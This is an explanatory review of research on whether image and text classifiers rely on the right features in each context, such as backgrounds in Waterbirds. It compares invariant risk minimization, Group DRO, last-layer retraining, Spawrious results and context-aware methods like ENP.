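# Testing whether image and text classifiers use the right features in each context

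## Features, contexts and what it means to switch

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or whether one sentence contradicts another. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they learn to use whatever features of those examples correlate with the label. Some of these features are reliable in one context but not in another. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can detect the speed of the car in the next lane. If the other car runs a red light, the self-driving car should not follow. If the other car slows down to turn left, a self-driving car going straight on has no reason to slow down, and braking suddenly could get it hit from behind. At a pedestrian crossing, though, the other car may be braking for someone the self-driving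 car can't detect, so its braking is a good reason to stop.

Neither fixed rule is safe, because a car that always copies its neighbour's speed will sometimes run a red light, and one that always ignores it will sometimes drive at a hidden pedestrian.

The background of a photograph raises the same difficulty. If a duck is in sharp focus, its shape and plumage are enough to identify it and a forest behind it can only mislead, but if the duck is blurred, the water around it may be the best evidence. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) includes real examples of both cases. One photograph shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. Another shows a spectacled bear with its facial markings partly hidden, where the surroundings help to identify it.

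### Features, reliance and the word "spurious"

A *feature* is a property of the input that a classifier can use, such as the neighbour's speed, the shape of a beak, or the presence of the word "never". *Reliance* is how much the classifier's output changes when a feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Researchers can measure this fairly directly with images. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) swapped the background behind an object and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same for the object.

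Text is harder to work with than images because it is difficult to change one word without changing anything else. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding unwanted cues in text classifiers, starts with a simpler check on existing data. It takes examples that contain a cue but whose correct label isn't the one that usually goes with it, and measures how often the classifier predicts the usual label anyway. It then compares this rate with the rate on examples without the cue. A higher rate with the cue suggests that the classifier relies on it but doesn't prove it, because texts with and without the cue may differ in other ways. *UNMASK* uses this check only to decide which cues justify generating altered texts.

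Whether a classifier relies on a feature is a factual question, separate from whether it *ought* to. Researchers usually call a feature "spurious" when they think a classifier shouldn't rely on it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but this definition is a poor guide to which features are useful for prediction. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the range of the tides, which is correlated with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Tides don't light up the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet the brightness of the night predicts the tides reasonably well.

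Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning papers use the term "spurious correlation" and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it does harm. One of these objections can apply to a correlation when another does not. Researchers who raise them also tend to treat a feature as good or bad in every context. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), does the same by defining a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label.

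The driving example requires a definition that can classify the same feature differently in different situations. Ghosal and colleagues start from the best possible predictor for a given situation. A feature is *reliable* in that situation if the predictor's output varies with the feature, and *spurious* if the output stays the same whatever value the feature takes. A spurious feature may correlate with the label in the training data, but it shouldn't determine the label, whether in that situation alone or in every situation. *Switching* means relying on a feature where it is reliable and ignoring it where it is spurious.

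This definition is weak because nobody has the best possible predictor. In practice, a person has to judge which features that predictor would use, and all of the objections that Bell and Wang collected can apply again to that judgment.

### Three meanings of "context"

Whether a feature is reliable depends on the *context*, a word the literature uses for several things. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, list object relationships, image backgrounds and experimental settings among its meanings. Three uses matter for what follows.

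In much of the work on images, "context" means the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) uses the word this way in measuring how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds even when the object is in plain view. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) also use it this way in *How Far Is Too Far?*, where a "context-sensitive" model is one that loses accuracy when an object appears in an unrelated scene.

Other researchers use "context" to mean the source of a batch of data, such as a hospital, camera or writer. The better word for this is *environment*. Bell and Wang discuss a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. Technicians placed a metal token in the corner of each image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals, and the network used the token to predict disease. Each hospital is an environment with its own imaging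 practices and rate of illness.

Ghosal and colleagues use "context" differently, to mean the condition that determines which features matter for a given input, such as the presence of a pedestrian crossing or the sharpness of the bird. From here on, "context" has only this meaning.

A background is itself a feature, and the context determines what a classifier should do with it. An environment covers many inputs, and the context can change from one input to the next. For example, a single drive through a city passes both traffic lights and crossings, so knowing which city the data came from is not enough to determine whether the classifier should take the neighbouring car's braking into account.

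### Waterbirds, and why ordinary training fails on it

Waterbirds is the standard dataset for studying spurious backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another collection. They cut along the pixel-level outlines that come with the bird photographs. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

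Two labels and two backgrounds make four *groups*, a group being the part of the data that shares a label and a value of the spurious feature. (Where the context varies too, researchers can split each group again by context.) *Just Train Twice* (2021) calls the two matching combinations the majority groups and the two mismatched ones the minority groups. The sizes, from *ExMap* (2024), are very uneven:

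| Group | Training images | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A rule that uses only the background would call every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. It would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but get every image in the two minority groups wrong. Average accuracy barely reflects this failure, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on, and the background rule's worst-group accuracy is zero.

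Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on water and half on land in the test set, so that they could measure accuracy on the minority groups properly. But when they report average test accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training data, so the background rule would still average 95%.

They then trained a standard image network in the ordinary way, known as *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). The "loss" is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and ERM adjusts the network to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

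average loss = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

The resulting network was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Random guessing between the two labels would be 50% accurate.

The average loss does not distinguish the bird from the background. Ye and colleagues point out that ERM will favour a spurious attribute when it is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn. In Waterbirds, that leaves 240 exceptions among 4,795 training images, which a large network can memorize and apparently does. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Memorizing those images does little to help a network classify new waterbirds on land. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorization to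 a small portion of a network's neurons. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where flipping a prediction requires changing fewer neurons for minority-group examples than for others.

Another experiment by Sagawa and colleagues fits this account well. They stopped ERM after one pass through the training data, before the network had time to memorize much. Average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. Both scores are close to those of the rule that uses only the background.

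### Two ways to go wrong

The mistake that Waterbirds exposes is using a feature where it misleads. A classifier can also ignore a feature where it would help, and Waterbirds cannot expose that. In its balanced test set the background carries no information about the bird, so a classifier loses nothing by discarding the background altogether. (Ghosal and colleagues made a version with some blurred birds for exactly this reason.)

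Outside such test sets, discarding the background can lower accuracy. Janouskova and colleagues cropped photographs to the object before giving them to SigLIP2, a recent model that matches images with text. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, cropping lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 77.2%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers had got wrong, cropping raised accuracy from 60.9% to 64.6%. Some of the loss on ImageNet may come from crops that missed the object, since they name finding the object as the main limitation of their method. But if backgrounds usually help and occasionally mislead, one would expect a loss on ImageNet and a gain on ImageNet-A.

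The most recent measurements support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Bersch and colleagues tested 35 vision models on objects cut out of ImageNet photographs. Putting an object on a plain or noisy background instead of its natural one lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When they pasted objects into other scenes, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower in the least related scenes than in the most related ones. For a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with a human element, accuracy rose as the scene became less related, which Bersch and colleagues do not explain. Because these results are averages over many images, they show that the models use backgrounds, but not whether they do so at the right times.

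A test for switching has to include cases where the background misleads and cases where it helps. Here is how three idealized classifiers would do on each:

| Classifier | Clear bird, misleading background | Blurred bird, helpful background |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | Wrong | Right |
| Uses only the bird | Right | Has to guess |
| Switches | Right | Right |

A classifier that uses only the bird can get a perfect score on a test of clear birds, and one that uses only the background can get a perfect score on a test of blurred birds, so neither test can identify the classifier that switches. The table leaves out the blurred bird on a misleading background because no classifier could be expected to get it right.

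A test can easily seem to cover both kinds of case when it doesn't. Madras and Zemel searched a large set of everyday photographs for "hard positives", where an object is present in unusual surroundings, and "hard negatives", where the surroundings are typical but the object is missing. One of their hard positives for "airplane" shows a cabin interior with no sky in view, and one of their hard negatives for "bowl" shows a big dinner table with plates but no bowls. A classifier that relies on surroundings will miss the airplane and report a bowl that isn't there. Both cases are useful, but the surroundings are misleading in each, so a classifier that ignored surroundings entirely could still do well on both.

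Ying and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 170 trained networks for each of two datasets, one with objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds and the other with objects pasted onto photographs of scenes. One test paired clear objects with random backgrounds. The other kept each object with its usual background but degraded the object with blur, fog and similar effects. Networks that did well on one test tended strongly to do badly on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for the coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for the scenes. In the degraded-object test on coloured backgrounds, each colour went with exactly one kind of object, so a classifier could have scored 100% from the colour alone. ERM scored 95.2% on that test, but 29.1% with clear objects on random colours.

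Ying and colleagues suggest that a network should use both, giving strong weight to the object and a small weight to the background, so that the background works as a tie-breaker when the object is hard to make out. Such a network would count as switching because it would rely more on the background as the bird became blurrier, even though no part of it was built to detect blur. In the driving example, however, the neighbour's brake lights look just as bright before a left turn as they do at a crossing, so the car has to take account of the crossing itself.

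## The view that a classifier should use the same features everywhere

Much of the research on misleading features aims to find features that are reliable in every setting and make the classifier rely only on those, rather than switch features between settings.

The best argument for using the same features everywhere is that shortcuts can fail under new conditions. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) discusses a collection of chest X-rays in which most images of a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that relies on the drain will do well on that collection but will tend to miss patients whom nobody has treated yet, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

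Developers usually can't predict which shortcuts a new hospital or camera will break. But if a feature's link to the label never changes, a classifier can rely on it even in places nobody thought of. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make this precise by judging a classifier f on its worst environment, counting environments that are absent from the training data:

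worst-environment loss = the largest R_e(f) over all possible environments e

Here R_e(f) is the classifier's average loss in environment e.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" illustrates the idea with three quantities. X₁ causes the target Y, which equals X₁ plus noise. X₂ is an effect of Y and equals Y plus a little more noise. In the two training environments, the noise in Y has a variance of 10 and 20. The best linear predictor that uses both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. The best predictor that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both. If X₂ is fixed at a million in a new environment, whatever Y is, the two-input predictor from the first environment will be wrong by about 910,000, while the one that uses only X₁ will do as well as before.

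If no such environment ever turns up, using only X₁ for safety makes the predictions much less accurate. In the first training environment, the predictor that uses only X₁ has a mean squared error of 10, compared with 0.91 for the predictor that uses both features.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues propose a way to find the stable features without having to specify the unstable ones. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. If researchers pool the photographs, they see only a strong correlation between cows and grass, but if they group the photographs by country, they can see that the correlation varies, which suggests that a classifier shouldn't rely on it.

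Invariant risk minimization (IRM) treats the network as two parts. The first part, Φ, turns an image into features, and the second part, w, turns the features into a label. IRM then looks for the pair that solves this problem:

minimize R₁(w∘Φ) + R₂(w∘Φ) + …

subject to: in every environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

If the features include the colour of the ground, the best w for the second country will give grass more weight than the best w for the first. No single w is best in both, so Φ has to drop the colour. If the features describe only the animal's shape, the same w can be best in both countries. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) similarly contrasts IRM, which has to minimize the loss in all environments at once, with ERM, which minimizes a single combined loss.

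Checking the constraint means solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix w as the number 1, which multiplies the network's output, and measure whether a slightly different number would lower the loss:

minimize the sum over environments of [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

A network that relies on grass to the degree that suits the pooled data will be overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second. Scaling its output down would help in the first and scaling it up would help in the second, so both slopes differ from zero and each adds to the penalty. The number λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

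They tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no classifier that used only shape could be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
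|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came within about six points of the accuracy of a network given images without colour. It did not require anyone to specify that colour was the problem, only to label each training example with its environment. IRM also lost almost 17 points of accuracy in the training environments, where colour was a better guide than shape.

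The theory behind IRM covers less than this experiment might suggest. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones, but only for linear models and only when there are enough training environments that differ sufficiently. Two random halves of one dataset, for example, would not be different enough. Arjovsky and colleagues tried but failed to extend the proof to nonlinear models, such as neural networks.

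In principle, IRM allows switching. Φ could pass on the background only when the bird is blurred, as long as the relationship between backgrounds and blurred birds is the same in every environment. IRM rules out any feature whose link to the label differs between environments even after Φ has taken the context into account. Φ must drop such a feature in every environment, including those where it works well.

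### Group DRO, reweighting and retraining the last layer

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) starts from groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize the largest of [average loss in group 1, …, average loss in group m]

A network that relies on the background has a high loss on waterbirds on land, and it can only lower this objective by getting better at those birds. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group and repeats four steps:

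1. Take a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by a factor that grows exponentially with that loss.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over training. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

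Changing the objective isn't enough for a large network, because it can fit every training image, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with ERM and Group DRO on CelebA, where the task was to predict blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% when trained to completion. When training was stopped early, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM only 25.0%. Strongly penalizing large weights had a similar effect.

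Reweighting, a simpler alternative, draws training examples from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared all three methods after tuning each. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
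| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds, 2.0 points lower on CelebA and 1.4 points lower on MultiNLI. Reweighting failed on MultiNLI, apparently because its fixed weights overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct for this during training.

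Arjovsky and colleagues object that minimizing the worst training loss amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training losses, so it can't discover which features are invariant. Sagawa and colleagues reply that this equivalence can fail for neural networks, and they construct a small example where no choice of weights gives the Group DRO solution. But their method is only meant to protect against new mixtures of the groups it was trained on, and it requires someone to name the spurious feature in advance and record its value for every training example.

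Two other methods need fewer of these labels. Just Train Twice, from 2021, first trains a network briefly with ERM and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network with those examples weighted several times more heavily. A briefly trained network gets most of the waterbirds on land wrong, so its mistakes are a rough substitute for a list of the examples in the minority groups.

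Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network with ERM, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to raise ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, slightly above the 90.6% they got from Group DRO. Applying DFR to the Group DRO network didn't improve it further. They conclude that the ERM network had already learned to recognize the birds, and that Group DRO helps mostly by giving the features better weights in the last layer. Those weights are the same for every image, though, so a network with a retrained last layer can use different features in different contexts only if the earlier layers already combine the background with the context.

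| Method | Labels needed besides the class |
|---|---|
| IRM | Environment of every training example |
| Group DRO | Group of every training example |
| Reweighting | Group of every training example |
| Just Train Twice | Groups in a validation set, for tuning |
| DFR | Groups in a held-out set, for the last layer |

### Spawrious, where the background always misleads

If a classifier should use the same features everywhere, a natural test is to change the other features and see whether accuracy drops. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built such a test, *Spawrious*, from about 152,000 artificial photographs of four dog breeds. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures, and used a captioning model to filter out images without a recognizable dog.

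The test comes in six versions. In three "one-to-one" versions, each breed has its own typical background during training, and the test moves the breeds around. This is the easy one:

| Breed | Usual training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Jungle |

The usual background appears in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show dogs on a beach. In the three "many-to-many" versions, two breeds share a pair of backgrounds, the other two breeds share another pair, and the test swaps the pairs.

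In the easy version, a classifier that used only the background would call every bulldog a labrador and vice versa, and would score zero, while one that used only the dog could score 100%. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features aren't always harmful and that people use surroundings too, but the background doesn't help on any image in their test, so relying on it can only lower the score. Results from Janouskova and colleagues show this effect. A network that they trained and tested on crops of the dog scored 96.4%. When they combined its predictions with those of a network given the whole picture, the score fell to 91.9%.

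Janouskova and colleagues (2025) also list scores for other training methods on this version, all with ResNet-50, a standard image network: 77.5% for ERM (ordinary training), 75.5% for IRM (invariance training), 80.6% for Group DRO and 90.2% for Just Train Twice. The first three match, to two decimal places, the scores that Lynch and colleagues published in 2023, so they were evidently copied from there. When Janouskova and colleagues trained their own network in the ordinary way, it scored 80.9%, which is 3.4 points above the listed ERM score. That difference is larger than the gap between ERM and IRM, so these scores don't show that invariance training is worse than ordinary training.

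ERM has no advantage on the other versions of the test either. Lynch and colleagues measured averages of 70.2% for ERM, 71.9% for IRM and 72.6% for Group DRO across all six versions. On the medium many-to-many version, IRM did best of the six methods they compared, with 67.8% against 53.1% for ERM. But with a smaller network, ResNet-18, IRM came last on average.

CORAL, another method in the comparison, did much better, with 89.7% on the easy version and 77.5% on average. It pushes the network to produce features with the same averages and spread in every environment, which is also a form of invariance. So the Spawrious results are evidence against IRM's particular penalty but little evidence against the goal of invariance.

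IRM may do poorly here because the training task is too easy. All the methods reached 98–99% accuracy on new images that resembled the training data. When a network is almost always right and confident, its loss is close to zero in both environments, and so is the slope that IRM penalizes. The coloured digits avoided this problem because some of their labels were randomly flipped. Group DRO has a different problem, because Lynch and colleagues used an implementation that treats each environment as a group, and most dogs in both environments are on their usual background. Just Train Twice works with individual images, and a network that relies on backgrounds should misclassify many of the dogs on the beach early in training, because the beach gives no clue to the breed.

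### What removing a feature costs

Removing a feature can lower accuracy if the remaining features are too weak, as they are for a blurred duck. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a feature can lower accuracy even when the remaining features completely determine the answer.

Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. Given z₁ and z₂, s adds no information. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many models fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang pick the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, tends towards such solutions.

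- Without s, that model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, and the squares add up to 4.
- With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, and the squares add up to only 2. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, its prediction is 2z₁ + αz₂.

The correct weight for z₂ is 2. The model without s is off by 2, and the model with s is off by the distance between α and 2. If α is between 0 and 4, removing s makes the model worse on every example where z₂ isn't zero. The training data contained no information about z₂, and using s happened to bring the weight for z₂ closer to 2.

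The guess can be good for one group and bad for another. If we add a third feature, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and train again on one example where only z₁ is nonzero, the model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its weight on z₂ is correct, but its weight on z₃ has the wrong sign. The model without s gives both a weight of zero. Removing s therefore hurts groups that differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups that differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove that removal isn't guaranteed to help even when the data is balanced so that the spurious feature and the label are independent. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another, which rises from 2/3 to 1 in one of their examples.

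They found similar effects in neural networks. For CelebA, they trained two networks to predict whether a person wore lipstick. One received photographs plus a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings, and the other received only the photographs.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | −3.4 |
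| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | +5.6 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | −10.9 |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | +25.8 |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | −1.0 |

The average hides differences between groups. The worst-off group gained the most, so whether the change counts as harm depends on what the developer wants. The result of an experiment on toxic comments is harder to defend. Removing identity terms such as "gay" lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 points, but accuracy on toxic comments that contained "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic ones rose by 19.

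These networks learned from only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples, and the argument is strongest when data are scarce. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, removing the feature reduced accuracy less as Khani and Liang added training data. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy on CelebA. They used the network that had the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second network without that input on those labels. The second network was 83.2% accurate.

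A newer objection is that adding an environment can remove features from the set a classifier is permitted to use, but never add them. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, consider features whose distribution, for a given label, has to be the same in every environment. Suppose a feature behaves the same way in hospitals A and B but differently in C. A classifier for A and B may use it, but once C joins the training data, the classifier can no longer use it in any of the three. Nguyen and colleagues prove that adding environments therefore never increases the information that the best permitted features carry about the label.

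The theorem doesn't establish how much information is lost, and some of the loss is desirable because it includes spurious features. In the paper's experiment, with a fixed training budget, accuracy on an unseen environment first rose and then fell as training environments were added. The paper's formal condition differs from IRM's, which concerns the label given the features, but adding an environment to IRM also adds a constraint without removing any. The paper proposes requiring invariance only within subsets of environments, using a network with several specialized parts and a component that sets how much each part contributes for a given input.

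### What the lost accuracy buys

Defenders of invariance reply that the lost accuracy was never dependable. IRM gave up 17 points on the coloured digits because it stopped using colour, whose correlation with the label later reversed. Khani and Liang prove that, in their linear setting, the model without the spurious feature always has the lower worst-case error if an adversary can set that feature to any value within its range. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, defend their own training method in the same way. They expect some loss of accuracy on familiar backgrounds, but argue that correlations with the background are often undesirable if the goal is robustness.

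Their method needs a mask for every training image that marks which regions belong to the object. A segmentation model can supply rough masks, and the finished classifier doesn't need any. For each region, they calculate how strongly it favours the correct class over each rival class k. Ordinary training adds up this evidence over the whole image. Context-regularized cross-entropy treats the background differently:

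loss = log of the sum over classes k of exp(−[evidence from the object] + [absolute size of the evidence from the background])

Because the formula uses the absolute size, background evidence for the correct class raises the loss as much as background evidence against it. When the image shows a waterbird, the loss penalizes evidence from a lake in the same way as evidence from a forest. The method therefore trains the network to ignore backgrounds even when they would help.

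Setpal and Liu tested it on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background. Reweighting can't help there, because the training data contain no mismatched birds to count more heavily. They also trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-BG, a set of images with replaced backgrounds.

| Test | Ordinary training | Context-regularized | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual backgrounds | 98.7% | 94.4% | −4.3 |
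| Waterbirds, swapped backgrounds | 41.7% | 73.3% | +31.6 |
| ImageNet, usual backgrounds | 82.9% | 81.9% | −1.1 |
| ImageNet, replaced backgrounds | 74.8% | 75.8% | +0.9 |

On the three many-to-many versions of Spawrious, the method scored between 4.7 and 11.8 points higher than ordinary training. On the hardest version, it reached 87.5% and ordinary training reached 81.5%. Lynch and colleagues, using the same type of network, got 58.7% with ordinary training on that version. The two results for ordinary training differ by 22.8 points, which is more than the new method gained, so scores from different papers are a poor guide to which method is best.

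Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often backgrounds are misleading. On Waterbirds, context-regularized training has the higher overall accuracy once about 12% of the images have swapped backgrounds, because its gain on those images is so large. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 54%, or about a third for a variant of the network with a finer grid of regions. A developer who expects mostly ordinary photographs would lose accuracy by using context-regularized training.

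A rare mistake in a hospital may matter far more than several common ones elsewhere, so average accuracy isn't the only consideration. But the case for using the same features everywhere is convincing only if the classifier can't detect when a feature has become unreliable. In the digit experiment, the colours gave no sign that their meaning had changed, so the only safe policy was to ignore them. In a blurred photo of a bird, however, the blur is visible, so a classifier could take it into account.

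## The view that the right features depend on the context

Ghosal and colleagues (2023) build switching into the goal of training. In their setting, which they call *contextual reliability*, each example arises in two steps. A context c comes up at random, such as "clear bird" or "blurred bird", and then an input x and its label y come up with the probabilities that hold in that context. Each context also contains subpopulations, such as the four combinations of bird and background. The classifier should do well on all of them in every context:

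minimize the largest of [average loss on subpopulation k in context c], over all k and all c

Waterbirds with some blurred birds has two contexts and four groups, which makes eight cells.

A feature that doesn't cause the label can still be useful in some contexts, because it may carry information about a cause that the classifier can't observe. At a crossing, the pedestrian is the reason to stop, but a neighbouring car's braking can indicate a pedestrian who is hidden from view. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) analyses a simple case. The target is Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, where C₁ is hidden, and the feature X = C₁ − C₂ + noise has no effect on Y. If every term has a variance of 1, the best prediction from C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. But if X then gains extra noise with a variance greater than 2, the same formula does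 worse than C₂ alone.

The worst-case goal rewards using the background for blurred birds only if the score leaves out the cells where the background doesn't match the bird. When birds are too blurred to recognize, a classifier that follows the background gets every waterbird on land wrong, while one that guesses gets about half of the birds right in every blurred cell, so guessing has the better worst case. Ghosal and colleagues leave the two cells with blurred birds on mismatched backgrounds out of their score, since nobody could identify those birds.

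Invariance training doesn't pursue this goal, because it uses one set of features in every context, and neither fixed rule is safe for the self-driving car. If every feature is reliable in some context, the method can't discard any of them, and Ghosal and colleagues point out that it then amounts to ordinary training. (They assume a stricter kind of invariance than IRM, which in principle allows switching.)

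Group DRO doesn't require a classifier to use the same features in every context, but it minimizes the worst loss only over the groups it is given. If those groups aren't divided by context, a classifier can do well on average in every group while failing in a rare context. Suppose 5% of the birds in each group are blurred. A classifier that gets every clear bird right and every blurred bird wrong scores 95% in all four groups.

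### Three ways to use context information

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that training needs some extra information about the context, and they compare three ways of supplying it.

The simplest approach is an *independent classifier per context* (ICC). Annotators label every training example with its context, and a separate classifier learns from the examples in each context. For a new input, the system predicts the context and applies the matching classifier.

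*Context-based robust optimization* (conDRO) is a version of Group DRO that splits each group into cells by context and minimizes the loss of the worst cell. It produces a single classifier that must learn to recognize the context internally. The number of cells can grow quickly. In Mountain Car, a toy problem where a program must drive a car up a slope, Ghosal and colleagues split the data by three current actions, three previous actions and two contexts, giving 18 cells.

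Their own proposal, *Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction* (ENP), uses feature annotations instead of context labels. For some of the training examples, annotators mark which features are reliable. Training then has two stages:

1. A *feature predictor* learns from the annotated examples to map an input to its set of reliable features.
2. A *target model* learns to predict the label from the input together with its set of reliable features. It uses the human annotation where there is one and the predicted set everywhere else, and training makes it ignore any feature outside the set.

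For a new input, the feature predictor runs first and passes its result to the target model.

To make the target model ignore a feature, Ghosal and colleagues scramble or erase the feature's value while keeping the label the same. The feature then stops being useful for predicting the label. The details differ between their experiments:

- With blurred birds, the feature predictor only decides whether the bird is blurred. The known outline of the bird then determines which pixels belong to the background, and training adds random noise to the pixels marked as spurious. At test time, they make several noisy copies of each image and average the target model's outputs.
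- In Mountain Car, the feature in question is the previous action. It helps when the reading of the car's velocity is noisy, because it indicates which way the car is heading. Where it is spurious, they replace it with a random action.
- In driving data from Waymo, a self-driving car company, the features are the other road users. Training randomly deletes those marked as spurious.

The bird experiment helps ENP considerably because the birds' outlines are available for the test images too. The feature predictor never has to find the bird and only has to make one yes-or-no prediction.

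### The case for annotating features

Ghosal and colleagues argue that feature annotations are cheaper than context labels, easier for people to provide, and less prone to overfitting.

The feature predictor can reduce annotation costs by filling in missing annotations, whereas ConDRO needs a context label for every training example. On the blurred birds, the predictor was 90% accurate with 0.5% of the training data annotated and 99.9% accurate with 10% annotated. It was less accurate on the driving data, reaching 77% with 1% annotated and 84.9% with 20%. Annotating 50% raised its accuracy only to 85%.

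These numbers show that a network can learn to predict annotations from a small sample, but that isn't specific to feature annotations. With the birds, the feature predictor actually predicts the context, so a developer could use it to label the rest of the training data as clear or blurred and then run conDRO or ICC on those labels without further annotation.

The argument about ease is stronger. A driver can point out which cars matter in a scene, but would struggle to divide thousands of scenes into a fixed list of contexts. Ghosal and colleagues couldn't test conDRO on the driving data because they had no such list. They could test ENP because Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, had already asked people to watch 20-second driving scenes and mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced the self-driving car. On average, the annotators marked only 13% of the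 road users in a scene.

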